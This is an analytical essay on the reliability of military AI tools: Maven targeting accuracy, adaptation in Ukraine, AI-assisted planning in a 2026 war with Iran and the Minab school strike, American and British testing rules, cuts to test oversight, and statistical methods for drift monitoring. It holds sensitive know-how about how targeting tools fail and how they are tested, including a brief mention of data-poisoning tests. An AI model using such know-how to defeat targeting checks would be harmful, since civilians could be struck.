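Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, while the Maven system did so about 60% of the time. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to about 30% or lower. The corps commander called the war in Ukraine "our laboratory", and according to The Kyiv Independent, it was the first chance to try Maven in a conventional ground war.

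A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often the software marks things that aren't there. Suppose a set of images contains 50 tanks and 950 other objects, and the software finds 60% of the tanks but also mistakes 2% of the other objects for tanks. It marks 30 real tanks and 19 false ones. A planner who counts the marks gets 49, close to the true 50, even though more than a third of the marks are wrong. If snow cuts the share of tanks found to 30% and changes nothing else, the count drops to 34, and the enemy seems to have withdrawn almost a third of its tanks even though none have left.

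A planner who knew both error rates could correct the count by subtracting the 19 false marks and dividing the rest by the share of tanks the software finds. In snow, that gives 15 / 0.3 = 50 tanks. Using the clear-weather rate instead would give 25, half the true number, so the correction works only if someone has tested the software in snow.

Image recognition has improved a great deal since both cases. Accuracy figures from different years are also a poor measure of progress. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building one week into an early combat trial. The later 60% was for different objects and images, so it doesn't show that the software got worse.

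*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, March 2026) still gave Maven's accuracy as roughly 60%, which suggests that no newer figure was public. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon has ended its public reports on weapons testing, so a newer figure may not appear soon. Outsiders cannot check whether the current version handles snow well.

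### How quickly conditions change in Ukraine

Few of the many accounts of rapid adaptation in Ukraine measure it. One exception is the testimony that Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave to a US House subcommittee in March 2024. He testified that Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming.

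A planner who assumes a 70% hit rate would send about 143 shells to hit 100 targets. At 6%, the same task takes about 1,670, or about 12 times as many.

Patt also told the subcommittee that a new weapon is most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. The record of one shell can't confirm such a general claim. The length of time also depends on whether one counts to a countermeasure's first appearance or to its widespread use. A new jammer may appear on one part of the front within days and take months to reach the rest, so a model could be out of date in one brigade and still accurate in a neighboring one.

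Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. He sees the results first-hand, but he gave no test data and did not say how the share had changed over time.

Measured figures for how long armies take to update their models in response are even scarcer. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of their release (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). But companies release models on their own schedule, and a new model has no information about a jammer that appeared last week unless someone supplies it.

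The delay matters relative to the enemy's pace. If the enemy changes something important at regular intervals, and the army's response takes less time than one interval, then

share of time out of date = response time / interval between changes.

If a change comes every 42 days and the response takes 30, the model is out of date 71% of the time. A response time of ten days would cut that to 24%, and one longer than 42 days would leave the model always out of date. The response time includes noticing the change, collecting outcomes, and retraining and testing the model. An army can save time by testing less, but it may then send its units an update that is worse than the old model.

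### AI planning in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said US forces had used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. A Pentagon spokesperson said classified use of the system rose 89% from one month to the next. At one point, use reached about 20 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) a day. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what the software produced.

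Officials have said more about targeting than about other kinds of planning. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign as head of US Central Command (CENTCOM). He said AI tools could cut work from hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. The Pentagon spokesperson said Maven can also draft courses of action, but no official has confirmed that planners used such drafts against Iran.

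Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes where these tasks fit in war planning. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places to avoid. Specialists match weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. One directorate then turns the database into a war plan, and another turns the plan into orders for units. Maven speeds up at least some of these steps.

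Accounts differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, inside Maven. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes Washington Post sources as saying that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and doesn't itself recommend targets. The New York Times (2026) also reported that Claude doesn't create targets directly, though it helps identify points of interest. The disagreement matters because a language model can invent a fact, while database software mostly repeats errors already in its records.

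None of these accounts describes an AI forecast of fuel, ammunition or repairs, although the war was a severe test for such forecasts. The DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that CENTCOM spread its forces across the region, often to bases new to them. The Pentagon estimated that US forces had used $22.3 billion of munitions by late June. Anyone with a forecast from February could compare it with that total, but none is public.

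No one seems to have published an independent assessment of the AI tools' forecasts or plans either. The inspector general's report covers costs, losses and diplomacy, and neither its summary nor its table of contents lists a review of AI. The Pentagon had planned to demonstrate its priority AI projects by July 2026, which might have produced some evidence. Kane and Chaudhry write that it missed the deadline and has not reported on the projects' progress.

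The course of the war is a poor substitute for assessing the AI tools directly. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Cooper reportedly told Washington in July that his forces had hit most of the targets on their list, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems are meant to produce as many high-value targets as possible and do not address whether more strikes bring victory. A system could therefore do that job well even if its side were losing the war for other reasons.

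### Announced successes and missing comparisons

The most quoted success comes from XVIII Airborne Corps. According to CSET, a team of 20 using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. An earlier CSET study, *Building the Tech Coalition*, attributes the result to a series of exercises in which the corps matched the best artillery efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers. The gain in staff time may well be real, but the 2003 figure comes from the invasion of Iraq, and an exercise two decades later differs from it in weapons, networks and enemy as well as software.

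Publicity can further distort how reliable a tool appears. Suppose 20 units try a tool, and it helps ten of them and fails the other ten. If the press reports eight of the successes but only one of the failures, readers see eight successes in nine reports. Publicity can also make a tool look worse than it is, because the press is more likely to report a disaster than a hundred days of adequate forecasts.

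Some failures may go unrecorded. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials in charge of ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their tools after fielding, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a force that doesn't assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations can't tell whether its tools help.

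Human staffs also make bad forecasts about how an enemy will act in a new war. Before the war, the US Army moved an operations centre from a base in Kuwait to Port Shuaiba, a commercial port, partly to make its forces harder to target. It judged that the port's commercial status would deter Iran from attacking. On 1 March an Iranian drone hit the building and killed six soldiers. Some of their comrades said that commanders had ignored warnings about the building's weak protection. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) contains no indication that AI played any part. Whether AI would have done better is unknown, because nobody has published human and AI forecasts for the same set of bases.

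### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian deaths, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and notes that as of June the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The software's part in the strike is known only from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

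The school building in Minab had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them some time between 2013 and 2016, but the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't linked to the database, according to Bloomberg's account, as summarised in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

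Bloomberg's sources said Maven then included the site among its recommended targets, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If the record said "military base", the software may have worked as designed. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Accounts of what the planners did are harder to reconcile. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Three sources told CNN that the target-development platform contained alerts and that planners, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If the planners saw a warning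 about the school and dismissed it, better software might have made no difference. If they were waiting for a warning that Maven could not give, the fault lies partly in its design or in their training. Both accounts could be true if the alerts and the recommendations appeared in different programs.

Another possible cause is the order for an overwhelming first assault, which Bloomberg's sources said left less time to check targets. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people.

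Such causes are hard to separate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one database entry in 500 wrongly lists a civilian building as military, and reviewers catch some of these errors before a strike.

| | Targets struck per day | Errors caught | Expected mistaken strikes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow planning | 100 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Fast planning, equally careful checks | 1,000 | 80% | 0.4 |
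| Fast planning, hurried checks | 1,000 | 50% | 1 |

Mistaken strikes are 25 times as frequent in the last row as in the first, although the database is no worse. A critic could blame the software that made the higher pace possible, but a defender of the software could blame the data, since correcting the database would eliminate mistaken strikes in every row. Because the factors multiply, no calculation can assign each a fixed share of the blame.

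The harm from faster planning also depends on how many targets the army would have struck without it. If the army would have struck the same 1,000 targets anyway, slow planning would also produce 0.4 mistaken strikes, spread over ten days. Speed then does harm only if it weakens the checks or leaves no time to correct the records.

Similar errors happened before such software existed. In 1999, US planners using outdated maps and databases mistakenly chose the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a target for NATO bombs. More automation might even have saved the school in Minab, which had its own website. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person, according to The Decoder.

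Investigators with access to the system's logs could find out whether any alert about the school appeared on a planner's screen and how long someone looked at the target before approving it. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but delayed the part that dealt with intelligence, according to CNN findings cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November, O'Connor reported.

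## Testing a tool before it is fielded

Wars have left so few usable records that most of the evidence about a tool has to come from tests before an army fields it. Suppose a company offers an armoured brigade a tool that forecasts fuel use two days ahead. The company trained it on six exercises in Germany, Poland and California, but the brigade may have to fight in northern Norway. The test outlined below would suit that case. The example and its numbers are made up.

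### Testing a fuel forecast step by step

The testers first write down which decision the forecast supports and which error matters. For example, a fuel officer decides each evening how many tankers to send forward. An unneeded tanker wastes a trip, but a missing one can leave a company of tanks stranded. The testers therefore count a failure whenever a battalion that relied on the forecast would have run out of fuel. They choose this measure before seeing any results so that they can't pick whichever one makes the tool look best. Average error would be a poor choice because it can favour forecasts that are too low, as the back-test on a fighter's generator showed.

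Next, the testers define the conditions the tool is meant for, such as temperatures from −30°C to 35°C, roads and open country, attack and defence. They also decide what the tool should do outside those limits, for example show a warning or give no forecast.

The baseline is the method the officer would use without the tool, here a planning table of litres per vehicle per day. In winter, testers should add fuel for heaters and idling engines to the table's figures, as a good officer would. Otherwise they would be comparing the tool with a weaker method than any competent officer would use.

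The testers then have the company retrain the tool six times, leaving out a different exercise each time, and use it to forecast the missing one. They also have the company retrain it without any winter days and forecast those, much as weather researchers removed every strong cyclone from a model's training data. If the tool does worse than the table in these tests, the brigade can stop before the more expensive steps.

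In a simulation, testers can combine conditions that never occurred together in the exercises. Three temperatures, three kinds of ground, three distances from the depot and three intensities of fighting make 81 combinations. A standard test design covers every pair of settings, such as extreme cold with heavy fighting, in nine runs, but it can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide. Testers can also feed in faulty data, such as a duplicate fuel report. The results are only as accurate as the designers' assumptions, such as how much fuel a tank burns at −30°C.

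After the simulation, an opposing team plays the enemy without a script. The team should play several rounds and be shown where the fuel tankers went in earlier rounds, because a real enemy would watch the roads. If the brigade runs out of fuel twice in the first round and nine times in the fifth, the opposing team has probably learned to predict the deliveries.

Finally, the fuel officers who will use the tool try it under time pressure. One group plans with the table and the other with the tool, then they swap methods on a fresh scenario so that a difference in skill between the groups does not bias the comparison. The testers also plant errors in a few forecasts to see how many the officers catch.

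### Why randomly chosen test records mislead

A company often tests its tool on a random tenth of its records, because this is easy and uses all the data. As with delivery times and soil strength, this makes the tool look more accurate than it is. For example, suppose average fuel use varies between exercises with a standard deviation of 30%, because of the ground, the season and the commander's style, while daily use within one exercise varies by only 10%.

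With a random split, the tool trains on some days from every exercise and is tested on the others. It can therefore forecast each exercise's usual level, and its typical error is about 10%.

In a seventh exercise, the tool has no such days to learn from. If nothing else in its data explains the differences between exercises, its best guess is the average of the other six, and its typical error is

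√(30² + 30²/6 + 10²) ≈ 34%.

The first term is the new exercise's difference from the long-run average, the second is the uncertainty in an average of only six exercises, and the third is the daily variation. The random test therefore understates the error by more than two-thirds. Withholding one whole exercise at a time gives the right figure, about 34%. A better tool might use temperature and slope to predict part of the difference between exercises, which would lower its error on this test.

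Even the 34% figure holds only for exercises that differ from one another as much as the first six did, and nobody fired at the tankers in any of those six.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a tool fails in a share p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n go well, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

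p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation is good once n is above about 20.

| Independent cases, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that a tool fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 cases without a failure. If the tool fails once, the testers need about 470 cases in all. A good tool can easily fail the 300-case test by chance. One that fails in only 0.5% of cases, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300.

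The cases also have to be independent. In the Air Force's second planning sprint, two tools each gave more than 6,000 answers to about 20 problems. If a tool misunderstands a problem, many of its 300 answers to that problem will be wrong together. Statisticians allow for this by converting the answers into an effective number of independent cases:

effective number = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where k is the number of problems, m is the number of answers to each, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same problem. With 20 problems, 300 answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the 6,000 answers are worth about 40 independent ones. If all the answers to a problem stand or fall together, they are worth 20. More answers would hardly help in either case, but more problems would.

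When testing a tool for use in a new war, the number of theatres in the test data matters more than the number of days. A tool that works in five theatres withheld from training might still have a 45% chance of failing in a sixth, even if the sixth is no more unusual than the others. No army has data from 300 theatres, so no test can show that a tool will fail in fewer than 1% of new ones.

It is much easier to show that a tool is better than the method it would replace. If the tool and the planning table were equally good, the tool would do better in all five theatres only 3% of the time. A better result in all five is fairly strong evidence that the tool is better, at least in theatres of this kind. A better result in only four is weak evidence, because an equally good tool would do better in at least four 19% of the time by luck.

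### American test rules

Military testing developed around aircraft. The US Air Force set up its test centre in 1951 to consolidate and standardise scattered test work and reduce accidents, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). The same aerodynamics apply over California and Norway, so testers can apply much of what they learn about an aircraft at one base to flights elsewhere. They have less reason to do this with a tool whose forecasts depend on where its records came from.

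The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main American rules for operational tests, in which typical users try a system under realistic conditions. The manual divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and adjust its settings on the second. Developers and testers share the third, and only testers have access to the fourth, the independent test set. This last set must share no records with the others and must include both familiar and out-of-distribution cases, so that testers can see how the system performs as conditions change.

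A team could split its data at random without breaking the ban on records shared between training and test data, so the out-of-distribution cases are the main test of how the model handles new conditions. The manual leaves test organisations to define how much testing is adequate. It suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the expected battlefield. It also tells testers to use existing scenarios, such as the Pentagon's defence planning scenarios. These may well be new to the model, but they describe situations that planners have already thought of.

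Testers must also attack the system, for example by poisoning its data, and simulate rare and dangerous conditions. They have to assess whether users notice when the system is working outside its expected limits. Each programme needs a plan for checks after fielding.

The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature, so it does not cover language models or trained agents, two of the three main ways of producing courses of action. Its main focus is supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known outcomes. A demand forecast trained on past orders is one such model.

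The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development. According to slides published by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, guidebooks explain how testers can do what the manuals require. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) want the Pentagon to stop treating testing as a single event and to start it at the beginning of a system's life.

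Both documents were still officially listed in early 2026, the manual on DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* and the guidebook on the Department of War's *DT&E of Software Guidebook* page, but the rules may have changed by late 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements that are not in a statute. That presumably includes the manual's requirements.

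The Pentagon is also trying to buy common test software. Its AI office had already sponsored a set of shared tools, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, mainly for image recognition. In March 2026 the department and the intelligence agencies asked companies to propose a broader system called Mystic Depot, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. It would run government-written tests on any company's model and check whether people and AI together do better than either alone. A commander needs this last comparison, but the reported results of the planning sprints did not include it. The request for proposals does not show that the department can run such tests.

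### British rules and NATO's planned standard

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, requires teams to define the conditions a system is designed for, called its operational design domain, and to test the system across them, including at the edges. The ministry states that no one can expect AI to be reliable outside that domain, but teams must still show that the system behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside it. For the fuel tool, that could mean showing that it gives a warning at −40°C instead of presenting its estimate as reliable.

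The directive is less clear about how to divide the data. A separate team should verify the model, if possible on data it has collected separately, with cases inside, on and beyond the boundary of the domain, which would suit a test for a new theatre. But when a team divides a single dataset, it should check that each part has the same characteristics as the whole. A random split meets this requirement well, while withholding all the data from Norway or from winter days deliberately violates it. A team with only one dataset could therefore follow the directive, use a random split and report the fuel tool's error as 10%.

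The directive also covers the baseline. Where AI replaces software or human judgement, teams must consider the existing performance targets, and they may be able to argue that the AI carries no greater risk than what it replaces. One principle it offers for this is "Globally At Least Equivalent" performance. That can hide a weakness if a team compares only overall averages, as in this example:

| | Failures on familiar days | Failures on unfamiliar days | Average with 5% unfamiliar days | Average with 60% unfamiliar days |
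|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 4% | 40% | 5.8% | 25.6% |
| Planning table | 7% | 15% | 7.4% | 11.8% |

The tool is better than the table in peacetime, when few days are unfamiliar, but it fails more than twice as often in a war where most days are unfamiliar. The team could avoid this by requiring the tool to match the table under each kind of condition separately, but the team would then need enough unfamiliar days for the test.

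The UK Ministry of Defence described the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet meet it should understand the risk and plan how to comply. In a 2025 report, the ministry called the directive its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. It has promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of meeting the directive's requirements. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has also published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as a guide to how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and document its safety.

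When the directive came out in November 2024, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. The ministry planned to use the board's work in later versions of its rules. A common standard would help allies accept one another's tests, but a British test in Estonia would be weak evidence of how a tool would perform in the Pacific.

### Fewer people to check the tests

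In the United States, the armed services run most operational tests themselves, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks them. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat. It reports directly to the defense secretary and to Congress, so a service seeking approval for a new system cannot simply overrule it. DOT&E also wrote the manual on AI testing.

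In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 civilian positions before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. A letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) gives 126 positions before the cuts, which presumably includes vacant posts. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though some of that fall was due to programmes finishing testing, merging or ending rather than to the cuts. The number of programmes per civilian position still rose from about three before the order to nearly six in June 2025, then fell to almost four in January 2026.

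The staff who remained after the cuts told GAO that they had taken on programmes in fields they did not know. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the gaps in expertise included electronic warfare. That gap matters for tests against a new enemy because jamming is one of the first things an enemy can change. The staff also lost access to central test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. Because the office oversees weapon programmes, the cuts probably affect the testing of targeting systems more than the testing of parts forecasts.

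The evidence so far shows a higher risk but no proven harm. GAO did not identify a system that reached troops with a fault the Pentagon's testing-oversight office would have caught. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials expected the cuts to reduce the quality of the office's second opinions but thought they might not affect safety. Weaker oversight also makes faults harder to find, so the lack of known cases is less reassuring than it would be with a full staff.

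Congress has since tried to protect the office through the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. The senators and representatives who signed the letter argue that the Pentagon is not meeting that requirement. They also object to the removal of the office's public annual reports. The Pentagon removed them because enemies could use AI to combine their unclassified details into a map of American weaknesses, according to Lebanon24, which cites Responsible Statecraft. That risk is plausible, but removing the reports also takes away outsiders' means of checking the tools.

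The office for responsible AI is also short of staff. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council where parts of the department share methods did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told GAO that more cooperation could have eased problems they had during that time.

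### Fielding first and testing in use

Hegseth has defended faster fielding as a way to reduce danger to troops, saying in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (Military Times). A unit that waits for a tool has to keep using the old method, which also leads to mistakes. Tests can take time without reducing risk much. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends adapting safety rules for tests to AI and autonomous systems, partly because an uncrewed vehicle that fails endangers fewer people than a crewed one.

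An example shows when it makes sense to field a tool before testing it. Suppose an army that plans with a table has 20 fuel shortages a month. A new tool has a 75% chance of reducing that to 12 and a 25% chance of raising it to 30. A six-month test would show which it does.

| Policy | Expected shortages in two years |
|---|---|
| Keep the planning table | 480 |
| Field the tool at once and never check it | 396 |
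| Test for six months, then field the tool only if it is good | 372 |
| Field the tool at once and withdraw it after three months if it is bad | 344 |

Fielding the tool at once and checking it in use gives the best result here, because units get the benefit of a good tool six months earlier. Testing first would be better only if units took more than 14 months to recognise a bad tool.

A bad tool may do far more harm in war and be harder to recognise, which would weaken the case for fielding a tool before testing it. If a bad tool caused 100 shortages a month, fielding it at once and withdrawing it after three months would lead to 396 expected shortages, more than testing first. Fielding first would be better only if units recognised the fault within about seven weeks.

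Peacetime use may not expose the fault. The brigade could use its fuel tool on German training grounds for two years without learning how it performs in an Arctic war. Before the tool is fielded, testers can at least withhold the winter data and have an opposing team attack the tankers. A test without these steps gives no better protection than peacetime use, so delaying fielding for it has little benefit. Use in a real war, however, provides evidence about the actual enemy that no earlier test could.

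Companies replace language models so often that test results soon go out of date, which strengthens the case for testing them in use. Kane and Chaudhry agree that testing a model once and deploying it forever no longer works, but they argue that the Pentagon has sped up adoption without building the capacity to test. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum named no office to provide assurance, directed no money to it, and kept the one-month deadline for deploying new models. They add that haste can backfire, because operators learn not to trust a model whose faults no one has mapped, and then stop using it.

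Testers can run a new model on 300 existing scenarios within a month, but writing that many would take them longer. Military planners had to draw up 1,257 requirements for just the ten crises in *MA-Bench*. An army that wants to adopt new models quickly would therefore have to write its test scenarios before the models exist, keep them secret from the developers and add new ones as the enemy changes.

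## Monitoring forecasts in use and falling back when they fail

A tool that passed its tests can still go wrong in the field, and it does less harm if its users notice early. Drift monitoring means checking during use whether a model's inputs differ from those seen in testing, whether its errors have grown, and whether its stated probabilities still match outcomes. If a check fails, staff need a fallback, which is a method, stock or procedure to use in place of the forecast.

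### Unfamiliar inputs

Checking the inputs gives the earliest warning, because staff can do it before anyone knows the outcome. A common method is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a new case lies from the average of the training data:

distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the new case, μ is the average case, and Σ records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. For two inputs this becomes

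distance² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²),

where a and b are the two inputs' differences from their averages, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them.

Suppose the temperatures in a fuel tool's records average 10°C with a standard deviation of 10°C, and daily driving averages 60 km with a standard deviation of 20 km. Units drove farther in warm weather, and the correlation between temperature and driving is 0.8. A day at 25°C with 90 km of driving has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.6 from the average. A day at −5°C with the same driving has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.7, although neither the temperature nor the driving is unusual by itself. If the inputs follow bell curves, only about 1% of days like those in the records have a Mahalanobis distance above 3. An alarm set at 3 would flag the cold day and seldom sound on familiar ones.

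The method fails if the inputs leave out whatever makes the new case different. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. They used the features the classifier had learned to compute Mahalanobis distance. Given one picture of a dog and one of a familiar class, this method would rate the dog as less familiar only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the classifier to learn features that separate dogs from cats.

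No detector can recognise every kind of unfamiliar input. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can be impossible even when new cases never overlap with old ones, because any finite set of records is consistent with too many definitions of normal. Detection becomes possible under extra assumptions, such as a minimum distance between new cases and old ones. An Arctic winter probably meets that condition for a tool trained on data from Germany, but an enemy can try to make a new situation look like an old one.

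An input check also misses a relationship shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as the drone attacks that tripled the brigade's loss of wheels. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that nobody can detect such a shift without outcomes. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested a detector that checks whether recent inputs can be told apart from old ones. In simulated data, it found input shifts after 1,000 cases but missed every relationship shift.

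### Growing errors

To catch a relationship shift, staff have to compare forecasts with outcomes. The simplest way is to set an alarm that sounds when weekly demand passes a limit. The average wait for it is

average wait = 1 / (chance of passing the limit in one week).

Suppose units need an average of four copies of a part per week and the alarm sounds when they need more than eight. The table assumes that demand follows the Poisson distribution, as the Air Force does for its spares kits. The table also includes a part that units need only once in ten weeks.

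| Average weekly demand | Alarm | Average wait after the rise | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 4 to 8 | Above 8 | 2.5 weeks | 47 weeks |
| Rises from 4 to 5 | Above 8 | 15 weeks | 47 weeks |
| Rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 2 or more | 57 weeks | 4 years |

Monitoring detects a doubling of demand for the common part in two and a half weeks. A 25% rise takes about 15 weeks to detect, by which time units have used about 15 more of the part than planned. For the rare part, even a doubling takes more than a year to detect, which may be longer than the war lasts.

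Lowering the limit would make the alarm faster but less useful. An alarm set to go off above six would detect the rise to five in about four weeks, but it would also give a false alarm every nine weeks. Even with one false alarm per part every 47 weeks, an agency monitoring 10,000 such parts would get more than 200 false alarms a week.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, makes better use of small errors by adding them up:

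new sum = max(0, old sum + demand − forecast − 1).

Subtracting 1 each week keeps ordinary variation from building up. Suppose the forecast is four, the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds five, and demand in four successive weeks is 6, 7, 5 and 8. The sum is then 1, 3, 3 and 6, so the alarm sounds in the fourth week, although demand never passed eight. On average this rule detects a rise from four to five in about 13 or 14 weeks, slightly sooner than the simple alarm, and raises a false alarm only about once in 67 weeks. The improvement is small because a few weeks of demand contain little information, whatever formula the staff use.

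Combining parts helps more, as long as their demand rises together. A hundred rare parts with an average demand of 0.1 a week each add up to ten a week. An alarm that goes off when total weekly demand exceeds 17 would detect a doubling of the total in about a week and a half, with a false alarm roughly every 70 weeks. But it would probably miss a doubling in only one of the hundred parts.

Staff can't tell from an error alarm what has changed, because errors can grow under either kind of shift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, calls the connection between a model's errors and relationship shift "rather vague" because it depends on the type of model. In Oda's tests, the error-based detectors also sounded alarms when only the inputs had shifted.

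Oda therefore built a monitor that estimates both kinds of shift and reports a third result when old and new inputs barely overlap. In 40 simulated runs, it raised no false alarms, missed no shifts and always identified the kind correctly. But it needed 500 to 1,650 cases to detect a shift. A battalion that reports its fuel use once a day would take more than a year to collect 500 cases, so the method suits a central agency with many transactions better than a single unit.

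### Probabilities that no longer match

Users often read a model's confidence as a probability without checking it, as Alalawi (2026), in *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, notes of software that detects intruders on computer networks. A simple check is to count how often outcomes fall inside the stated range:

coverage = 1 − (misses / number of recent forecasts).

If a tool gives 90% ranges, about two outcomes in 20 should fall outside them. If six do, coverage is 70%. A calibrated tool would have six or more misses in 20 only about 1% of the time, assuming the misses are independent.

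Adaptive conformal prediction uses the misses to correct the ranges. Ordinary conformal prediction takes a model's past errors and makes the range just wide enough to have covered, say, 90% of them. The adaptive version, from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, changes that percentage after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ).

Here α is the share of misses the user will accept in the long run, αₜ is the share used to set the current range, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 4.5 percentage points and widens the next range. A hit raises αₜ by half a point and narrows the next range slightly.

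Suppose a brigade's daily fuel forecast is 100,000 litres and its past errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10,000 litres. Heavy fighting then raises daily use to 130,000 litres.

| Day | αₜ | Forecast range (thousand litres) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 84–116 | Miss |
| 2 | 5.5% | 81–119 | Miss |
| 3 | 1% | 74–126 | Miss |
| 4 | Below zero | Unlimited | Covered |

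A fuel officer can't use an unlimited range to decide how many tankers to send, but it is a clear signal to use the fallback. As the new errors enter the record, the method can give finite ranges again, though they will be much wider than before the fighting.

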